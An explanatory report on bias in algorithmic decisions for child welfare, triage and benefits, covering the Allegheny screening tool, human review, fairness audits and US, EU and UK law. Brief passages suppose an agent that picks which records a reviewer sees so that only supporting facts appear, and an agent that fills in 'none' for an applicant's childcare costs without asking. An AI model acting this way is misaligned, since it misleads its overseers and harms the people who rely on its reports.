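Institutions most often rely on human review. One of the most closely studied examples is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, staff there have used scores from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model rather than an AI agent, to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate.

A call screener reads the report, checks the family's county records and recommends whether to investigate. The screener then runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20, and a supervisor makes the decision. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) explain in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that the first version combined two predictions. One was the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other was the chance that the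 child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Staff saw the highest score across both predictions and all the children in the family. The county's human services department (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) says the tool predicts the chance that a judge will order the child's removal within two years.

These targets are proxies for harm to a child. They depend on who reports a family and on what caseworkers and judges decide, so bias in those decisions can affect the score. The county investigates the highest-scoring cases by default, though a supervisor can override this.

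Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's real decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. They found a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children under the score alone and 9 points under the staff's decisions. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations:

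| Children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the score existed | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

More children of both races would be investigated under the hypothetical score-only policy, which could by itself widen the gap. But the ratio between the groups is also higher under that policy, at 1.36 compared with 1.16 when staff are involved.

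In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole case and adjusted for factors the score could not include. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant, though the first version of the tool used criminal history.

It is unclear whether the staff's decisions were also more accurate. In the original data, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the score was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%, and the researchers withdrew their conclusion. Both were judged against the outcomes that the tool is built to predict, which are not what the workers were trying to predict.

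### Criticism and the county's reply

The study's main critics, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), call its comparison purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to work without people. Their paper, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compares decisions before and after the tool's introduction, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Reports involving Black children had been 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals from home within three months by 1.7 points, or about half. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, so they have an interest in the result.

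The two studies are compatible. Staff may have reduced the disparity that the score would have produced alone, while the score reduced the disparity in decisions staff had made without it. The size of the second effect is less certain because the table, which counts children instead of reports and covers fewer years, shows a fall of only 0.7 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues found most of the improvement among high-scoring reports, where the default is to investigate. This suggests that the default helped make decisions more consistent.

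Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) says racial differences in outcomes shrank after the county introduced the tool and made related changes in policy and practice, and may have disappeared for removals. In an Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, Logan Stapleton called the county's strong statements on accuracy and disparity misleading. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county responded to press coverage of the tool's effect on racial disparity by listing points it considered inaccurate. The county also stresses that the tool supports rather than replaces professional judgement.

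Researchers have studied disability less than race. The ACLU found that the tool could rate households with a disabled member as riskier. Youth Today reports that a family's use of county mental health and similar services could raise its score by up to three points. The ACLU's analysts say a different design could have made the tool less discriminatory with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They also say the county and the designers never answered their request for comments. Fortune (2023) reports that a Pittsburgh lawyer complained to the US Justice Department on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability whose daughter was in foster care. Families and their lawyers may not see the scores, so they cannot tell whether the score affected their case.

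### When reviewers defer to a machine

Reviewers protect people only if they can recognise a bad recommendation. This could be tested in Allegheny, where a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores for a time. A study summarised by Talking Machines found that workers' decisions moved closer to the score after the tool was introduced, but that workers followed the score less often when it was wrong. They did not know the correct score, so other information about the family must have made them doubt the displayed one.

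People can also increase bias when they override an algorithm's recommendations. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of bail hearings in which judges departed from a risk score's recommendations more for some defendants than for others. The judges' decisions were more racially unequal than both the score's recommendations and judges' decisions before the score existed. In the care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors could overrule the software but corrected very little.

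The best evidence that people and a score can do better together comes from a randomized trial. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly chose the reported families for whom child-protection teams could look up a score like Allegheny's. The teams, of about five social workers each, still made their own decisions. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them time on family history and let them concentrate on what had changed.

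With the score, gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were about half as large, but the reductions were not statistically significant. Teams also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, at a rate closer to that of other low-scoring children. Only 4% of the children were Black, so the trial provides little evidence of how the tool would affect Black children elsewhere.

Grimon and Mills credit the workers' group discussion of each case and their access to information that the tool lacked. The score improved equity more in larger teams, but team sizes were not randomly assigned. Allegheny's screeners also had to form a view before they ran the tool, which may make them less likely to defer to it. Alamoudi and colleagues write that good explanations can help clinicians judge when to trust a recommendation, while poor ones increase overreliance. They suggest showing the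 main reasons for a triage level and how uncertain it is.

An AI agent can remove some of these conditions. Child-protection workers read the allegation and the family's records themselves, but if an agent chooses which records to open and writes the summary, the reviewer may see only the facts that support its recommendation. A hospital could keep some of the human review independent by having a nurse assess a sample of patients before seeing the agent's answer, though none of these studies tested this.

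### AI support for triage nurses

AI support can improve care for patients as a whole. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study by Taylor and colleagues of a tool that advises nurses during triage. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. These results come from real use, and such evidence is rarer and more valuable than results on written cases.

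The summary gives no results by ethnicity, sex, age or language, so the effect on equality is unknown. Overall results can improve while the gap between groups grows. Suppose 900 critical patients speak the majority language and 100 do not. A tool raises the share that nurses recognise as critical from 80% to 90% in the first group and leaves it at 70% in the second. The overall rate rises from 79% to 88%, while the gap doubles from 10 points to 20. Nobody is worse off in this example, and withdrawing the tool would mean 90 fewer patients were correctly assessed, so the sensible response would be to keep the tool and fix the gap.

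### Pilots and results by group

A small pilot can prevent a great deal of harm, as it did in Amsterdam, where the city dropped its fraud model after trying it on about 1,600 applications. But a small pilot can detect only large problems. A hospital would need a lot of data to detect a 5-point difference between groups in the share of urgent cases caught, which Alamoudi and colleagues give as an example of a limit.

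Suppose a triage agent recognises 85% of urgent patients in one group and 80% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the hospital needs about 900 urgent patients from each group, or about 18,000 patients per group if one in 20 is urgent. With only 100 urgent patients per group, a 5-point limit would give frequent false alarms, because the measured rates would differ by more than 5 points over a quarter of the time even if the agent recognised 85% in both groups.

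Hospitals and clinics can study more patients by pooling their results. Alamoudi and colleagues report that patients in England submitted 8.3 million online requests to general practices in October 2025. They recommend reporting results by characteristics such as ethnicity, education, disability and language, and regularly checking whether a model's performance has changed. Very few triage studies use designs that could show what an AI tool caused.

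A breakdown by group covers only people who reached the system. Younger, richer and better-educated patients use internet consultations more, so an agent could treat all its users equally while others never get past the online form. The hospital also has to find out which patients were urgent, including those the agent sent home, or it will miss the most serious errors.

### Appeals that restore benefits quickly

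Some wrong decisions will get through any review, so the harm also depends on how soon someone corrects them. The Dutch parents who lost childcare benefit over a missing document suffered partly because many could not find out which one. A quick appeal would have limited the damage even with the same risk model.

Fast appeals help only people who appeal. If an agency wrongly stops the benefits of 100 families and 40 of them appeal, cutting the wait from 90 days to 10 spares those 40 families 80 days without benefits. The other 60 gain nothing, and they may be the families who found the original form hardest. Using successful appeals to measure bias has the same weakness, because a group that rarely appeals will seem to have suffered few errors.

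An agency can reach more people if getting benefits restored is easier than filing an appeal. California's procedure for restoring food aid after a late report, for example, does not require recipients to show that the state made a mistake. An agency can also keep paying benefits until a person has reviewed the case. This protects families who would otherwise miss a month's rent, but the agency will pay some ineligible people for longer and may later ask for the money back. There appears to be no published trial of either approach with AI-assisted decisions, so the evidence for them comes from failures in systems that lacked them.

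### AI systems that audit other models

Careful audits need people who understand both medicine and fairness measures, and too few people do. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System for Bias Mitigation*, tested whether AI agents could do part of the auditing of models that detect colorectal cancer in people under 50. Black, Hispanic and poorer patients with this disease tend to be diagnosed later and have worse survival.

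The system has two agents. The first searches 39 medical articles, 17 of which do not focus on disparities, and summarizes which groups fare worse and why. The second reads the summary and recommends fairness measures from a library. Because the main danger here is a missed cancer, a good answer would be to compare how often the model misses the disease in each group.

The researchers scored each answer by how closely its meaning matched an expert-reviewed statement, with 1 as a perfect match. They ran each set-up 100 times on three models. With the largest model, searching the articles raised the first agent's average score from 0.792 to 0.830. The second agent's library clearly improved its score only with the smallest model, from 0.596 to 0.686.

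These scores show that the agents can produce text resembling an expert's advice, but not that the advice was right, as the researchers acknowledge. A recommendation to compare false positives would miss the main harm, yet it could score almost as well as one to compare false negatives because the sentences are so similar. The agents also never examined a working cancer model or any patient data. Finding the fault in the care-programme software required later health records, which a literature search could not have replaced. For now, such a system could help a small hospital plan an audit, but a person would still have to check the plan and carry it out.

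### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the training target | Nearly doubled the Black share of patients selected for extra care | The new target is also a proxy |
| Reweighting the training data | Evened out wrong flags in Amsterdam's tests | Disparities returned in the pilot, mostly reversed |
| Anti-bias instructions | Reduced bias in many models | Stopped working in realistic hiring prompts and sometimes increased bias |
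| Removing demographic details | Cut one triage model's flip rate to its instability floor | Proxies remain, and the model loses facts that doctors need |
| Editing internal representations | Kept hiring gaps below 2.5 points | A related method barely worked on realistic clinical tasks |
| Teams that read several versions of a patient | Narrowed the gap between agents in most designs | A chain of agents widened it for three of five models |
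| Reviewing the riskiest decisions first | Reviewers saw 92% of unequal pairs instead of 66% | Misses cases with no refusal and no mention of a group |
| Human review | In Allegheny, a gap of 7 points instead of 18 under the score alone | Doctors corrected little, and bail judges increased the disparity |
| AI support for triage nurses | Better recognition of critical patients | Effect on each group unknown |
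| Small pilots | Stopped Amsterdam's model before wider use | Too few cases to detect moderate gaps |
| Outcomes by group | Can reveal gaps that an average hides | Leaves out people who never reach the system |
| Fast appeals | No trial with AI-assisted decisions | No help for people who do not appeal |
| AI fairness auditors | Advice closer to an expert's wording | No test on a working model |

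## What does the law require?

Most of the remedies in the previous section are voluntary. As of late 2026, few laws clearly require a hospital to compare its agent's results by group or a welfare agency to run a pilot. US hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by clinical tools, but federal agencies have stopped treating unintended racial disparities as violations of the main civil rights law on federal funding. The EU has adopted more detailed duties, which begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

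### Intended and unintended discrimination

A hospital that makes Black patients wait longer because they are Black discriminates intentionally, which US lawyers call disparate treatment. If it ranks all patients by past spending and Black patients fare worse as a result, that is disparate impact, which does not require intent. The care-programme software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is a clear example of disparate impact, because its developer had left race out of the software's inputs.

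Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. That includes most hospitals and state welfare agencies. The Supreme Court has read the statute as covering only intentional discrimination. Federal agencies had written regulations that also banned discriminatory effects, but in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Court held that individuals could not sue to enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to the agencies.

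The agencies are now repealing these regulations. The Department of Justice (2025) removed its own in December 2025, following an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Department of Agriculture, which runs food aid, made the same change in June 2026 (*USDA Finalizes Rule Eliminating Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Regulations*). HHS, the federal health department, followed in July. It says it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when judging whether someone discriminated intentionally.

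LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) concludes that people harmed by unintended racial effects are now "effectively without recourse under Title VI". Some other laws still cover such effects, including the Fair Housing Act and, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, some state and local laws.

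European law also distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination, but bans both. An indirect effect is lawful only if the institution can justify it, and a claimant does not have to prove a motive. Once the facts suggest discrimination, the institution has to show there was none. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights applied this rule to the childcare benefits scandal.

Language models are hard to classify under the American categories. Wang and colleagues' triage teams gave more urgent ratings when a description said "Black" instead of "white". Such a system responds to a patient's stated race, which a spending formula does not, but nobody at a hospital using it would have intended the difference, so it is unclear whether a court would call this intentional. A hospital that had measured the gap and kept using the system would be easier to accuse than one that had never measured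 it, so a rule that depends on intent can discourage testing.

### The US rule on clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. Section 92.210 of the federal rule *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) applies this ban to software. It covers any tool, automated or not, that a hospital, insurer or other covered organisation uses "to support clinical decision-making". That clearly includes a triage agent but probably not an agent that only sends bills, although the general ban on discrimination still applies to the hospital's billing.

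The organisation must not discriminate through such a tool. Since May 2025 it has also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the wider regulation's provisions on gender identity, but HHS (2026) confirmed in June that the other provisions remain in force.

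The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, which do not reliably show whether a tool is biased. The care-programme software would be covered because it used age and sex, even though the harm it caused concerned race. A tool that used only spending and postcodes might not be covered, however unequal its results. This gap matters less for an agent that reads whole medical notes, because these nearly always give the patient's age and sex. The regulation is also weak more generally, because it does not define "reasonable efforts", require a particular test or limit how much results may differ between groups.

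The repeal of the Title VI regulations probably also weakens section 92.210. LeadingAge notes that HHS formally changed only its Title VI rules, but the Section 1557 regulation takes its specific prohibitions on racial discrimination from those rules. A hospital must still look for risks in its tools, but it is less clear what HHS would do if the hospital found an unintended racial gap and left it in place.

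The regulation is more specific about language. Hospitals must take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access to care, and offer a qualified interpreter when interpretation is required. A qualified human translator must review any machine translation of a text that is critical to a patient's rights or where accuracy is essential. If the 58-year-old woman in the first section has limited English, an agent's unreviewed translation of her discharge instructions would not be enough.

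HHS can order an organisation that discriminates to remedy the effects, and can ultimately suspend or end its federal funding.

### Benefit decisions reserved for public employees

Section 1557 does not cover food aid or unemployment insurance, but other US rules limit who may decide these claims. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, trace "merit staffing" requirements to the New Deal, when the government set up its main benefit programmes. These rules reserve benefit decisions for civil servants hired on merit and protected from political pressure. Other federal policies direct agencies to outsource their technology. A state that follows those policies by buying an agent to review claims can therefore break the merit staffing rules.

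Agencies have traditionally let contractors and software give general guidance but left advice about particular claims to public employees. An agent makes this division less clear when it answers a question about one person's pay slips. If a caseworker then approves the agent's recommendation without much thought, the agent has mostly made a decision that is formally the caseworker's.

Ho and colleagues argue that the Constitution already requires more than a signature. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the state must offer people a hearing before it stops their welfare payments. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made the required procedure depend partly on the risk that the state will wrongly take away a benefit. An agency that has not tested its AI system cannot know that risk, so Ho and colleagues conclude that using AI without evaluation probably violates due process.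 Their argument is not yet an established legal rule. They also show that evaluation is practical. The US tax service, for example, has long measured the quality of its telephone help line, including after it added automated assistance.

Federal advice on AI in benefits programs has been voluntary. In a plan for state and local agencies, HHS (2024) classified AI tools as high-risk whether they make eligibility decisions or only recommend them, but it stated that its recommendations were "not mandatory". President Trump revoked the executive order behind the plan in January 2025.

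### California and Colorado

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, governs health insurers that use AI to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The software must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only group data, and must not discriminate. Only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may refuse or delay care on grounds of medical necessity. The law would apply to an agent that reviews prior authorization requests, but not to one that triages patients in an emergency department.

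In 2024, Colorado passed what supporters called the first comprehensive AI law in the country, but repealed it in May 2026, before its main duties took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the replacement, SB 26-189, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also drops the requirement to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

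Colorado's new AI law still covers health care and essential government services, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). When an automated tool materially influences an important decision about someone, the law requires transparency and documentation and gives that person certain rights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the law will take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Claimants will find it easier to learn that software played a part in a decision, but the law will no longer require anyone to check beforehand whether the software treats groups equally.

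### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act puts its heaviest duties on uses that it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to reduce or reclaim them. It also lists emergency patient triage, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes. The Act treats these uses as high-risk because they could do serious harm. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples for organisations that have to apply the Act, points to the effect of benefit decisions on people's livelihoods and fundamental rights.

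The table compares some of the Commission's examples with the evidence in earlier sections.

| Task | Commission's view | Evidence of unequal results |
|---|---|---|
| Flag benefit applications for possible fraud | High-risk, even if a case handler takes over | Dutch models flagged groups unequally |
| Allocate home-care hours | High-risk | An error in Arkansas cut hours for people with cerebral palsy |
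| Rank patients in an emergency department | High-risk | Some models gave women lower urgency |
| Summarise medical reports for a benefits decision | Exempt if the case handler must review the relevant information | One model more often understated women's needs |
| Turn an applicant's speech into text and summarise it | Exempt if the case handler is present and can check the summary | More recognition errors with some accents |
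| Match people to services and pre-fill applications | Outside the category | Browser agents guessed missing facts |

Fraud screening counts as high-risk because a flag can delay or suspend a payment, no matter who makes the final decision. On this reading, Britain's argument that a caseworker always decides would not have exempted its model for benefit advances.

The exemptions are harder to defend because they assume a case handler will notice what a summary leaves out, when people often write and buy summaries so that nobody has to read the whole file. A developer that relies on an exemption must still document its reasoning, and authorities can ask to see it.

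For high-risk systems, the Act divides the work between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it:

- **Data.** Under Article 10, the provider must use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people concerned. It must also examine them for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce those biases.
- **Human oversight.** Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, resist automation bias and override its output. The deployer must assign this job to staff with the necessary training and authority.
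- **Impact assessment.** Under Article 27, public bodies and private providers of public services must describe, before first use of a system listed in Annex III, whom it will affect, what harm it could do to them, and what they will do if that harm occurs.

None of these articles sets a maximum flip rate or specifies which of the fairness tests in the first section to use. A provider could meet the data requirement even if its system has unequal error rates.

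Checking for bias often requires sensitive data, because comparing error rates by ethnicity requires knowing people's ethnicity. Article 4a of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, added in 2026, allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. A hospital can therefore run its own tests without relying on the vendor's.

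The same amendment postponed the main duties, which were due in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, which include medical devices (National Law Review, 2026). Benefit systems have the earlier date, but a triage agent could have either. The Commission's example of an Annex III triage system ranks patients "without performing clinical assessment". An agent that interprets chest pressure as a possible heart attack performs a clinical assessment, so it may count as a medical device and have until August 2028.

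### Decisions that software makes alone

In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, but people can generally still contest the decision and have a human review it. The rules are stricter when the decision uses health data.

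The word "solely" limits this protection, because an agency can avoid it by adding a caseworker to the process. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a triage level that nurses almost always accept.

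The UK loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about the decisions, let them respond, and offer human review and a way to contest the result. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use health data or other sensitive information. An agency could therefore let an agent decide a claim from pay slips, but would need stronger legal grounds to let it decide a disability claim. Under the Act, human involvement counts only if it is "meaningful", which rules out a caseworker approving everything unread.

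### Two equally ill patients

Suppose a hospital's agent assigns level 3 to the 58-year-old woman with chest pressure and level 2 to a man with the same illness. She waits an hour longer than he does and suffers lasting heart damage.

In the United States, section 92.210 already requires the hospital to look for this risk but lets it choose the method. The regulation puts no direct duty on a vendor that is not a covered organisation. In the EU, the GDPR already requires an impact assessment for large-scale use of health data. The AI Act will later require the vendor to examine its data for bias, and may require the hospital to assess the effect on patients' rights.

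The agent cannot be liable, because it is not a legal person. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website chatbot, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In the woman's case, the hospital is the most obvious defendant because it chose the agent and decided how staff would supervise it. A nurse who ignored clear warning signs might share the blame. The vendor's liability is less certain in the United States, where courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and compensates for injury, but not for discrimination alone.

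The woman may not need to prove discrimination. In a negligence claim, she would have to show that a competent nurse would have chosen level 2 and that the delay caused the damage. That could be easier than proving bias, since chest pressure at her age is a well-known warning sign. But negligence law does not help when both levels are medically defensible, as they were for the feverish man whose urgency level changed with his race, because such a patient can complain only about being treated differently.

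Her own file will not reveal that difference, and if an expert ran it again as a man's, the level might change by chance. A test on many cases would be more useful, such as Young and Matthews' comparison of female and male versions of each case. If random changes are equally common in both directions, they account for about as many downgrades of women as of men, and the patient's sex accounts for the women's remaining downgrades:

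share due to sex = (women downgraded − men downgraded) / women downgraded

| Model and cases | Women downgraded | Men downgraded | Share due to sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, chest pain | 91 | 10 | 89% |
| DeepSeek, per 1,000 pairs of all cases | 82 | 38 | 54% |
| Gemini, per 1,000 pairs of all cases | 67 | 50 | 25% |

US civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. If a woman could first show that the agent would have rated a man higher, the chest pain figure would be strong evidence that sex affected her level. The 54% would be borderline, and Gemini's 25% would fall short, even though Gemini disadvantaged women on average. Courts may also want evidence about the individual patient.

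Even the 89% would show only that the patient's sex affected the model's output, not that anyone at the hospital intended it to. She would also need the version of the model that assessed her, its settings and its records, all of which the hospital or vendor holds. A US court can order them to hand over evidence, but she would first have to suspect the agent and find a lawyer. The AI Act will require deployers to keep the records a high-risk system automatically generates for at least six months.

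### A wrong fact in an application

Suppose the father of two uses his own agent to apply for food aid, and it enters "none" for childcare costs without asking him. The person who signs a US food-aid application is responsible for its contents, whoever typed them. If a mistake, even an innocent one, leads to an overpayment, the household generally has to repay it. A fraud penalty requires intent, which the father could dispute by showing what he told the agent.

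The missing childcare costs would instead make his payment too small. States generally have to make up lost benefits when the agency made the error, but not when the household did. He would therefore lose the money unless he could recover it from the agent's developer. The developer's terms of use may exclude liability, and a few hundred dollars would rarely justify a lawsuit.

No law described here clearly requires the developer to test whether its agent enters wrong facts more often for unusual households. Section 1557 and the merit staffing rules bind institutions. The Commission excludes tools that match people to services and pre-fill applications from the AI Act's category for benefit decisions, provided they do not assess eligibility. The EU's product liability rules do not cover a purely financial loss like this one. But if the welfare agency's own agent flags the father's application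 because of the error, that agent is high-risk under the AI Act.

### The case for and against stricter duties

Only the institution or its vendor can easily look for a pattern across thousands of cases, which is a good reason to make them responsible for doing so. The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* argues that without protection against unintended effects, discrimination in health care will be harder to find and remedy. The argument is especially strong for software, which can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

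The Department of Justice argues that holding institutions liable for unequal effects pushes them to take race into account so that their statistics look right. It says this treats people as members of groups instead of individuals and may violate the Constitution. Some technical remedies, such as setting a different cut-off for each race, do raise this problem. Changing a training target from cost to illness does not, because developers can make that change without using race. The objection is therefore stronger against a duty to produce equal results than against a duty to measure results.

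Measuring also takes work, and the Department of Justice includes impact analyses among the burdens of the old rules. Requiring each small hospital to test on its own would produce a lot of paperwork and little knowledge, so it may be better to make vendors pool results from their customers. The EU gave a more practical reason for its delay, saying that the technical standards meant to explain how to comply were not ready.

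Strict duties could also delay tools that help people. Ho and colleagues report that for much of 2020, over a third of applicants for unemployment insurance waited more than a month for benefits. In 2023, staff handled nearly half of food-aid denials improperly or without adequate notice. If an agency has to prove fairness only for AI, it may keep a slower and less accurate process because nobody has to test it.

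The best-supported reform would therefore be a duty to measure errors and outcomes by group and publish the results, whether software or staff make the decision. This duty would have applied to Amsterdam's caseworkers as well as its model, though it would not settle which fairness test should take priority.
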